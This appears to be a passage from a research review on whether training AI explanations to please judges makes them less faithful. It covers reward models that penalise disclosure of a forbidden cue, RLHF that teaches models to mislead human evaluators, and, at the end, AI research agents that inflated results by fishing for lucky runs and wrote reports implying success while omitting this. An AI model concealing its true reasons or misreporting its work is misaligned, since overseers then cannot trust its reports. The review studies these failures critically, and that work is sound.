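Training therefore pushes the model towards silent use. Reducing the penalty for acknowledgment does not change this, because silent use earns a higher reward as long as there is any penalty. With no penalty, both earn 0.9 and training favors neither. The result then depends on what the model did before, or on something minor such as the judge's preference for short explanations.

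*Tell Me Why* (2025) finds a similar result in a mathematical model of experts who advise a supervisor and give reasons. An expert earns the same pay for any reason that would lead the supervisor to the same belief, so the expert gains nothing by giving the true one. The paper suggests also paying experts according to the supervisor's later accuracy, because later experts can properly combine a reason with their own information only if it is the true one.

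Another remedy is to catch silent use. Suppose an auditor detects it with probability *d* and the penalty is *P*. Silent use then earns 0.9 − *dP* on average, which is less than ignoring the postcode when:

*d* > 0.3 / *P*

If the penalty for detection is 0.5, the same as the penalty for acknowledging the postcode, the auditor has to catch more than 60% of cases. If detection removes the whole reward of 0.9, the auditor only has to catch just over a third.

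In both cases the model does best by ignoring the postcode, because acknowledging it still earns only 0.4. That is a good result if a lender should never use the cue, as with race, but the bank loses accuracy if the cue is legitimate. Acknowledgment earns the most only if its penalty is smaller than the 0.3 that the cue adds and detection is likely enough to make silence earn less. The table shows the rewards for different penalties, with *P* fixed at 0.5.

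| What the model does | Acknowledging costs 0.5 | Acknowledging costs 0.1 | Acknowledging is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the postcode | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uses it and acknowledges it | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Uses it silently, never caught | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uses it silently, caught half of the time | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When the penalty for acknowledging an unwelcome reason is 0.5, silence is still the best option even if the auditor catches half of the cases. When the penalty is only 0.1, acknowledging is best if the auditor catches more than 20%. A developer who wants faithful explanations may therefore gain more from judges who tolerate unwelcome reasons than from a better detector.

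### When the argument applies

The incentive exists only if the judge cannot check anything beyond the text. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between the judge's score and the true value would disappear if the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaves. They call this case unrealistic, but random audits bring a judge somewhat closer to it.

For training on approval to make explanations less faithful, judges must also dislike the true reason. A model that diagnoses diabetes from a patient's blood sugar can report this and win approval, so training would reward a faithful explanation. The loss of faithfulness should be concentrated in cases where judges would disapprove of the true reason, such as a leaked answer, a guess or a prejudice. Average faithfulness could then stay the same or rise while it fell in the cases that auditors care about.

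Finally, the model must be able to leave the reason out without losing much accuracy. Leaving it out of a post-hoc explanation has no effect on accuracy, because the answer already exists, but leaving it out of a reasoning trace can lower accuracy if the model needs to write a step down to use it. Suppose that leaving the postcode out of the trace lowered accuracy from 0.9 to 0.7. The model would still earn more reward by using the postcode silently than by ignoring it, and it would lose this advantage only if accuracy fell below 0.6. The experiments with filler text suggest that models can do some useful computation without writing it down, so written reasoning only partly protects against silent use. Training experiments are needed to measure how strong the incentive is in practice.

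### Whether plausibility is a proper goal

Some researchers defend plausibility because people need explanations they can understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and intelligible to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues accept that plausibility sometimes matters more than faithfulness. For example, if a student asks a model for the value of 5!, a faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised it, but 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would help the student more.

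Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate two questions. The student wants to know why 5! is 120, which is a question about mathematics, so she needs a correct and clear explanation that doesn't have to describe the model. Someone who asks why the *model* answered 120 needs a faithful explanation, even if it is dull. Readers go wrong when they mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

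*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes an expert who points out that generative AI can add correct information that was not part of the original classification. That information could help a patient understand her illness, but it would mislead her about the classifier unless the explanation kept it separate from the classification. Another expert warns that a false explanation in medicine could be especially dangerous.

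The hierarchy also treats two meanings of plausibility as one. The bank's statement that it would have approved the same application from the other side of the street is easy to understand but hard to believe. An explanation has to make sense to its readers, but it does not have to convince them that the decision was sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same distinction, holding that a user should be able to follow the steps a model took and then decide for herself whether they were reasonable.

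*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls it desirable for explanations to be both plausible and faithful. The incentive argument does not rule this out, but the training has to include a signal about faithfulness, which the judges' approval cannot supply.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose designing systems whose explanations include only claims the system can guarantee. In their alternative to the two-part system, the predictor first reads the whole review and reaches a verdict. The selector then highlights some words, and the system checks that the predictor reaches the same verdict from those words alone. The system presents the highlighted words as evidence for the verdict, a role that people can understand and the check confirms.

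This is an improvement, but the guarantee is modest. If the predictor would also call the review negative from "disappointed" alone, that highlight passes the check and the influence of "Iran" stays hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not include everything the predictor considered. To detect the influence of "Iran", someone would still have to replace it with "Hawaii" and see whether the prediction changes.

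A third position is that usefulness is the better target. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest that people treat a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than as a report of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. She can check that evidence against the patient's records, so it matters little whether the model relied on it.

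This works only for readers who can evaluate the argument. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats explanations as information for a decision-maker and concludes that a minimally rational person needs *some* relevant prior knowledge to benefit from one. The paper judges an explanation by whether it improves decisions. Unfaithful explanations, such as the imaginary heat maps that highlighted random words, can pass that test.

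Herrewijnen and colleagues do not go that far. They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This claim seems to conflict with their advice to treat explanations as arguments, since a doctor can safely act on a sound argument wherever it came from. Their warning holds when the action depends on what the model did, as when an engineer looks for a fault, a regulator looks for discrimination or a refused applicant wants to know what to change.

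## Training experiments on explanations optimised to please

The incentive argument predicts that training on approval will teach a model to leave out reasons the judge penalises, if the judge sees only the text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this prediction on two tasks where they knew in advance which reason the judge would penalise.

### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

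In the "Math Book" task, a model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt also contains a short "math book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them, including the problem the model has to answer, along with an instruction not to use the solutions.

In the pronoun task, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. One sentence is about a client who called a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "___ service and products". The prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

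The cue is the solution in the maths task and the profession in the pronoun task. The researchers measured its effect by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and seeing how the answers changed. A language model then checked whether each explanation acknowledged the cue. Its judgements matched the researchers' 95% of the time on maths but only 79% on pronouns, where it tended to find acknowledgments that weren't there.

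The judges were two publicly available reward models, which score a response using only the prompt and the response's text. To test what the larger one rewarded, the researchers had another model write three responses to each of 200 maths problems: a wrong one, a correct one that disclosed using the solution, and a correct one that didn't. The reward model gave high scores to the correct responses without the disclosure and lower scores to those with it. When the researchers removed the instruction restricting use of the solution from the prompt, both kinds of correct response scored highly. The reward model was therefore penalising disclosure of a breach of the instruction, rather than any mention of the solution.

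### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Optimising for approval does not require training. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, generated 16 responses to each question, and the larger reward model selected the highest-scoring one. The table's figures without the cue come from subtracting the gaps the researchers report.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
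| Maths: correct answers without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Maths: solution acknowledged | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns: profession acknowledged | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The rise in accuracy and fall in acknowledgments on maths are weak evidence of more cheating and less honesty. Accuracy rose by 22 points when there was no solution to copy and by 18 when there was one, so the reward model was apparently mostly selecting better mathematics. Acknowledgments fell by only two or three responses on 254 test problems.

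The pronoun results are better evidence. Without the profession, stereotyped answers stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, so the reward model was favouring answers that used the cue. The effect of the profession grew by about 13 points while acknowledgments grew by only 7, so the model more often used the profession without acknowledging it.

It is less clear that the model became more likely to conceal the profession's influence when it relied on it. If every acknowledgment came with a stereotyped answer, the model acknowledged the profession in 41% of its stereotyped answers before the selection and 42% afterwards. Unfaithful explanations can become more common simply because a model uses a forbidden cue more often.

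Ferreira and colleagues also counted individual unfaithful explanations, cases where the answer was correct (or stereotyped) only with the cue present and where the explanation didn't acknowledge the cue. This count rose steadily as the reward model had more responses to choose from. Part of the rise comes from the method, which compared the best of 16 responses with the cue to a random response without it. The best of 16 will more often be correct even if the model never uses the solution.

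### Training on the reward model's choices

The researchers then trained the model itself with a common form of preference optimisation. They generated ten responses to each training question and trained the model towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one. Two tasks, two reward models and two ways of collecting answers gave eight comparisons with the untrained model. In seven of them, the cue's effect on the answers grew, while its effect on acknowledgments grew less or shrank. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same result in seven of eight comparisons.

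Ferreira and colleagues also tried to fix this by giving the reward model information about what had caused the answer. For each response, they ran the model again without the cue. If the answer was correct (or stereotyped) with the cue but not without it, they added a sentence to the response before the reward model scored it. On maths, the sentence was "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

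The table shows the share of explanations that were unfaithful, counted case by case. This comparison is fair because the same trained model answered with and without the cue.

| Task and how answers were collected | Before training | Smaller reward model | Smaller, with added sentence | Larger reward model | Larger, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one answer | 24.8% | 25.7% | 22.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% |
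| Maths, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 34.0% | 31.6% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| Pronouns, one answer | 13.7% | 13.2% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 12.3% |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 25.0% | 11.7% |

Ordinary training raised the unfaithful share in six of the eight comparisons. The rises on maths with one answer are small enough to be chance, but the rise on pronouns with the larger reward model is not. The smaller reward model lowered the unfaithful share on pronouns. Ferreira and colleagues note that reward models differ in which violations they penalise and how heavily, so the effect seems to depend on which reward model is used.

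The added sentence lowered the unfaithful share in all eight comparisons, and in six of them the share fell below its level before training. In a separate test with the best-of-16 method, adding the sentence to *every* response had little effect, so the improvement came from the information rather than the wording.

This remedy mainly discourages using the cue. The researchers added the sentence whether or not the explanation already mentioned the cue, so a model gained nothing by mentioning it. This fits the earlier reward example, in which detecting silent use made ignoring the postcode the best option. A developer also has to know which cue to remove and, in this version, the correct answer. A second version needed no answer key, because it added the sentence whenever removing the cue changed the model's answer. It lowered the unfaithful share in only six of the eight comparisons.

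Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier experiments as further evidence that penalising undesirable reasoning in the text can hide it without stopping the behaviour.

### Human judges and convincing mistakes

Reward models only imitate human judgements, so a model could learn to get high scores from a reward model in ways that a person would see through. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of such training carry over to people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

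The researchers trained two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and could read both the passage and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

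| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Arguments that people had found convincing | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Responses that chatbot users preferred | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the outputs more often, although the outputs had barely become more correct. The paper's abstract reports that the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% and 18.3%. These are percentage points, so the relative increases are much larger. On the programming task, the researchers used an automatic substitute for human feedback. They had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing similar tests.

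The trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. On one question about academic publishing, the model made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. In another case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the version written before training, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

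This experiment measured correctness, not faithfulness. It seems unlikely that invented statistics led the model to its answer, but nobody tested that. The experiment did show that training on approval, or a close imitation of it, can make text more persuasive to real people without making it more accurate. The time limits probably increased the effect, though many chatbot users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

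### Training that rewards correct answers

Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and the output has the right format, so nobody has to read the reasoning or find it convincing. If this training makes reasoning traces less faithful, the cause is something other than optimisation to please readers.

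Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found that it may do so. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to meet two conditions:

- It could not change position without explaining why, either in its ordinary response or after the flawed argument.
- The flawed argument had to change the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

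They compared versions of two small models that had gone through different training. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate example solutions.

| Training | MiMo-7B: faithful | Olmo-3-7B: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the score by 10 to 14 points. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed it, so the combination may matter more than the reward. In a separate analysis of four other models, a common reward for reasoning steps averaged 0.63 when the reasoning and answer were consistent and 0.67 when they were not, so a reward like this does not encourage consistency.

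A model can also score lower for recovering from errors, a skill this training is meant to teach. If it identifies the planted argument as wrong, explains the mistake and returns to its original answer, it still counts as unfaithful under the definition because the argument did not change its answer. The most common failure across the 12 models in the main test was an unexplained change of position, which is more serious. But a model that has become better at recovering from errors could still score lower without its ordinary explanations getting worse.

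Developers typically train commercial models with both rewards for approval and rewards for correct answers. If a new version's explanations were less faithful than the last version's, outsiders could not tell which kind of reward had caused the change.

### Training explanations to match human rationales

Some researchers optimise for plausibility more directly by training a model so that its explanations highlight what people say is important. They hope the model will then *use* what people say is important.

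*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this hope on image classifiers trained to recognise clothing. The researchers added a shortcut to the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually indicated the correct answer, and then trained classifiers in several ways. Some methods changed the explanation by penalising heat maps that highlighted anything outside the item of clothing, or by pushing the map to match the item's outline. Another changed the training data by adding images with everything except the clothing removed.

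The methods that acted on the heat map were best at making it plausible, raising the share of importance that fell on the clothing by as much as 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer predicted the answer, these methods improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 points for methods that changed the images. Faithfulness, which the researchers measured by altering parts of the image in order of their supposed importance, rose in some settings and fell in others.

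In one case, training with all the methods together made a classifier rely more on the clothing and less on the square. Its heat maps also shifted towards the clothing, but they became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had changed more than the classifier's behaviour. The original maps highlighted the square, which looked wrong to a person but accurately reflected what the classifier used. After training, the maps looked right but understated how much the classifier still relied on the square.

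Plausibility here means overlap with the outline of the clothing, so no people rated these explanations. The mixed results also go against a simple rule that more plausible explanations are less faithful.

### Training for both properties at once

A developer who wants plausible and faithful explanations can reward both. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained a text classifier together with an extractor that highlights the words behind each answer. The training minimises three things at once:

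Total loss = error on the task + *a* × unfaithfulness + *b* × mismatch with human rationales

Unfaithfulness here combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the researchers choose *a* and *b*. On film reviews, the results were as follows:

| How the highlights were produced | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attribution method, no training of explanations | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
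| Trained for plausibility only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
| Trained for both | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |

Across five datasets, training for plausibility alone produced the most plausible but least faithful highlights of all the methods that used human rationales. On film reviews, however, these highlights were no less faithful than those from the standard method, which was not optimised for plausibility. The result therefore does not clearly support the third claim, since training for plausibility failed to improve faithfulness there but did not reduce it.

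Training for both plausibility and faithfulness produced good results on both. Five people rated how well the resulting highlights fitted the model's answers, giving an average of 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for highlights made by humans. However, Chan and colleagues found a small trade-off when they changed the size of the extractor's final component. The largest version matched human rationales slightly better than the simplest one (84.5 against 82.6 out of 100) but had worse sufficiency (0.154 against 0.113).

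*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) extended this approach so that the extractor also learns directly from the faithfulness part of the loss. On e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, training for both plausibility and faithfulness raised overlap with human rationales from an F1 of 0.25 to 0.79. Comprehensiveness improved from 0.243 to 0.329 and sufficiency from 0.205 to 0.059, with almost no loss of accuracy.

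Even when Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained for plausibility alone, faithfulness on e-SNLI stayed high, probably because the classifier makes its prediction from the words that the extractor selects. Other researchers got the same result with a similar design. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini varied the weights on plausibility and faithfulness and found a "slight reverse correlation" between them. A trade-off can therefore exist, but in these experiments it was small and depended on the task.

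The explanations were less reliable when the model was wrong. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.049 for correct answers and 0.157 for wrong ones, which means the model depended less on the highlights when it was wrong. F1 fell only from 0.80 to 0.70, so the highlights still looked fairly human. A reader who used their plausibility to decide whether to trust an answer would get little warning that it was wrong.

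Both methods improve faithfulness partly by changing the model. The faithfulness part of the loss trains the classifier to depend on whatever the extractor highlights. In the loan example, this would mean retraining the bank's model until the letter about debts became true. That may be a better outcome than a more accurate letter about postcodes, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the old model refused.

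### Training on people's decisions

Developers can also train on human responses other than approval. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded explanations for helping people make correct decisions. People judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The explanations listed hints about what to look for, such as a particular turn of phrase, without giving a verdict.

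The method has three steps:

1. Collect people's decisions. Volunteers made 21,263 judgments with the help of hints from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, and were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.
2. Train a simulator on these decisions to predict how people will respond to a given post and set of hints.
3. Train a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that the simulator expects to lead people to the correct answer.

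If *q* is the predicted probability that a person will decide correctly, the main part of the reward is:

Reward = 1 + ln(*q*), with a minimum of −5

Hints that leave people guessing (*q* = 0.5) receive a reward of about 0.31, and hints that make a correct decision very likely (*q* = 0.9) receive 0.89. Hints that mislead most people (*q* = 0.1) receive −1.30, so training penalises misleading hints much more than it rewards good ones.

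In a new experiment with 693 people, those who saw the resulting hints had an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. In the same experiment, people who saw hints trained on an AI judge's preferences were right 51.0% of the time. When the researchers trained the simulator on decisions by a language model imitating a person, accuracy was 55.1%. These groups are a fairer comparison than the earlier figure of 51.3%, which came from different people, posts and models. Every group saw hints, so the experiment doesn't show how much the hints helped.

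The preference-trained hints show that an explanation can appeal to a judge without helping its readers. For AI-written posts, the AI judge preferred hints that suggested a human author more than 83% of the time. People who saw hints trained on those preferences recognised only 45.7% of the AI-written posts. The judge was a language model, though, so training on human preferences might have had a different effect.

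Shu and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and their reward does not depend on it. In one example, an AI-written post describes feeling "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint about neatly balanced emotions suggests an AI author, while a hint about informal words such as "pumped" suggests a human one. Both hints are accurate about the post. The training rewards whichever hint leads people to the right answer, whether or not Qwen would rely on it to classify the post. Arguments for and against an answer mainly make readers more cautious, but such hints can steer them towards a particular conclusion. This is useful while the hints are right, but readers cannot learn from them how the model works or when it will fail.

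### How well the third claim holds up

Ferreira and colleagues' preference-training experiments come closest to a clean test of the claim that optimising for approval lowers faithfulness, because they compare trained and untrained copies of the same model. The results support the claim when the judge reads only the text and penalises the true reason. The experiments covered two tasks and two small models, and one reward model had the opposite effect on the pronoun task. Training also changed the answers, so it is hard to tell whether the models used the cue more or concealed it more.

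The instruction that forbade the cue resembles cases that matter in practice. A bank or employer could tell a model to ignore race and gender, and a judge would then mark down any explanation that said the model had used them. These experiments give no evidence that rewarding approval would lead a model to give a different reason when its true one is unobjectionable.

The evidence does not establish that training explanations to please people generally makes them less faithful. In the studies of highlighted words and heat maps, training for plausibility alone did not reliably lower faithfulness, and adding a direct reward for faithfulness improved both. None of these studies trained a model on real people's approval and then measured whether its written explanations had become less faithful. A convincing test would need both the human evaluators that Wen and colleagues used and the planted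 cues that Ferreira and colleagues used.

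## Evidence from use in medicine, research and mathematics

Patients, loan officers, research managers and mathematicians now read AI-written accounts of results that they could not easily have produced themselves. These accounts can be wrong about the result or about how the AI reached it. Suppose an AI research assistant tests 20 versions of a method, and the best one raises accuracy by 2 points. The assistant would misdescribe the process if it reported testing only one version, and the result if it reported a gain of 5 points.

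Faithfulness concerns the process, but the two errors can be connected. If the best of the 20 versions won by luck, the gain may vanish when someone repeats the experiment, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 has little reason to suspect this. Each setting has some checks that do not depend on how convincing the account is:

| What people read | Check on the process | Check on the result |
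|---|---|---|
| A medical answer with reasons | Add or remove a fact and see whether the answer changes | Compare the answer with test results and medical evidence |
| A story about a prediction | Compare the stated reasons with computed importance scores, and test those scores on the model | Compare the story with the model's actual prediction |
| An AI's research report | Read the logs of every run | Repeat the experiment |
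| Prose about a computer-checked proof | Compare the prose with the formal proof | Compare the prose with the formal statement of the theorem |

Evidence from these settings is limited. None of the studies below measured both how convincing people found an account and how faithfully that account described the process. They can show that misleading accounts occur in practice, but not whether readers would have found them less convincing than faithful ones.

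### Medical answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests of faithfulness to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

The first test checked whether the facts that a model cited mattered to its answer. Each model listed up to five reasons, each with a short quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the reasons were often unfaithful.

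That inference is weak. In one of the researchers' own examples, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. They blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. Levy and colleagues' deletion test also had trouble with repeated facts, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists this problem as a limitation of the medical study. Also, a doctor who had used all three clues could still reach the same diagnosis from two of them.

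Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them. Their own figures show the opposite:

| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 5% | 31% | 92% | 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 11% | 14% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 9% | 22% | 89% | 84% |

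The percentages in the second column are larger, but they apply to far fewer questions. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers to lose and only 8 wrong ones to correct. Five per cent of 92 is about 4.6 and 31% of 8 is about 2.5, so removals did harm nearly twice as often as they helped. For the other two models the ratio is higher still. (The paper's text puts Claude's loss of accuracy at 1 point, but the 8 points in its table fit the other figures.)

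The second test checked whether the position of the right answer in earlier examples affected the models' answers. The models first received three worked examples in which the right answer was always B. They then wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the new questions. No explanation mentioned position, but position hardly affected the answers, so the explanations omitted little.

The third test, which used planted cues, gives the strongest evidence. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" that pointed to a wrong option. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude's accuracy fell from 89% to 20%, and the other two models had similar drops. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in 51% of Claude's explanations and in none of the others'. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned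 the hint. A mention would still have warned a reader that something other than the patient's symptoms had influenced the answer.

For the human evaluation, the researchers collected one reply from each model to each of 30 posts from a forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5, with different questions for each group.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
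|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

Laypeople trusted the three models almost equally, although the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness. The model that physicians rated least accurate gave the replies that laypeople found easiest to understand. Laypeople did notice which model gave clearer steps to take, and their ranking on this matched the physicians' ranking.

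A model's average ratings do not show whether a patient can tell its good replies from its bad ones. Across the 30 posts, the correlation between laypeople's trust and physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. Only the Gemini correlation is statistically significant. Both panels' average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5, so noise would have roughly halved any true correlation.

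The physicians judged the replies by their own medical knowledge, much as Han and colleagues' experts judged heat maps. That is the right way to assess medical advice, but it assesses only the result. Nobody rated whether a reply matched how the model had reached it, and the physicians had no way to know, yet Afolabi and colleagues describe the scores as measures of faithfulness. The three tests had also examined explanations other than the rated replies, so the study measured faithfulness and people's impressions on different texts.

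### Stories about predictions

Banks and insurers often use models that make predictions from tables of facts about people. The feature attribution method SHAP can show how much each fact pushed a prediction up or down, but a chart of 30 numbers is hard to read. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn the numbers into prose. They gave it the data, the prediction and the SHAP values, and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made that prediction. The story had to use the largest SHAP values and end with a summary, partly because earlier research suggested that short texts with a summary are more persuasive.

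Over 90% of the laypeople surveyed found the stories convincing. They had seen the story and a description of the data, but not the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed if the story got a value wrong. A separate group of data scientists did see the values, and 83% of them said they were likely to use such stories to communicate with a general audience.

Another survey came closer to testing what laypeople had learned from an explanation. They answered questions about credit decisions, some with a story and some with a SHAP chart, and were right significantly more often with the story. One question tested this by asking what would probably happen to the decision if two facts changed. But another asked which statement corresponded to the story or chart, and a reader could answer that correctly from a story that misreported the SHAP values.

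Martens and colleagues also had GPT-4 write stories about misclassified images. A program blurred one part of an image at a time to find a part that changed the classification when blurred, and GPT-4 explained why that part might have caused the mistake. More than 75% of participants found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own. The blurring shows that the part affected the classification, but the procedure doesn't test GPT-4's explanation of why it did.

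The same gap exists in stories based on SHAP. *How good is my story?* (2024), which proposes automatic checks on such stories, gives the example of a model that predicts whether a football team will win an award. The story might be that many fouls lowered the team's chances because people dislike aggressive play. A program can use the SHAP values to confirm that fouls counted against the team. It cannot confirm the reason, which GPT-4 added from general knowledge. Fouls may instead have counted against the team because losing teams commit more of them.

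The paper explores measures for these added assumptions, such as perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model). An assumption with low perplexity resembles what people usually write, so perplexity is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes a narrative from a description of the scores by its cause-and-effect claims, which the scores cannot support. According to the paper, Martens and colleagues showed large improvements in comprehensibility and preference, but a narrative could achieve both even if its causal claims were wrong.

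In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether explanations written by a language model were believable and whether they were correct. Nine experts and 11 laypeople read dialogues about a credit decision or a diabetes risk. For each of 20 user questions, they compared a reply from a fixed template with one from a GPT-4 model instructed to use only the information provided. The annotators could see the original explanation and had to mark any added information as incorrect, however plausible it was.

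| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 |
| Experts: factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Laypeople: plausibility | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Laypeople: factual correctness | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both experts and laypeople found the language model's replies more plausible, but experts found them less correct, while laypeople found them about equally correct. The paper's abstract states that laypeople rated the language model as more accurate, but that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

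The experts objected most strongly to replies based on SHAP, for which their average correctness rating fell from 4.55 with the template to 2.35 with the language model. Feustel and colleagues attributed this partly to the SHAP chart's axis, which they had reversed to make the chart easier to read. The language model sometimes failed to account for the reversal and treated blue bars as negative. A reply could therefore describe a fact that had helped an applicant as one that had hurt her. Laypeople also rated the language model's SHAP replies lower for correctness, though not significantly, but still preferred them to the template's.

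These correctness scores are still impressions. Overall, experts agreed among themselves about correctness little more than they would by chance, and so did laypeople, although the experts agreed somewhat about the SHAP replies and the laypeople about replies that described counterfactuals. A technical fault also hid the SHAP charts from some annotators. A program can check for the sign error without a human judge by comparing the direction the prose gives for each fact with the sign of its SHAP value. Even a story that passes this check would be only as faithful as the SHAP values, which are themselves an explanation that needs testing against the model.

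### Research reports

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared the agents' methods with SDPO, a recent human invention that the first two models tested had never seen.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gains. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of them on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for slower training and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success.

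Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, so the new method would look better if that run were compared with a single run of the old one. Records of the agents' work show that both recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

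The reports were therefore wrong about both the process and the result. They also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents' reasoning had drawn on. Owen and Bye judge that the reports misled by omission rather than direct falsehood, much like the bank's letter about debts.

Exposure to SDPO did not make later models more candid. GPT-6 Astra probably had the SDPO paper in its training data, and it built its method from a partial copy of SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention the name or that its method was based on earlier work. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

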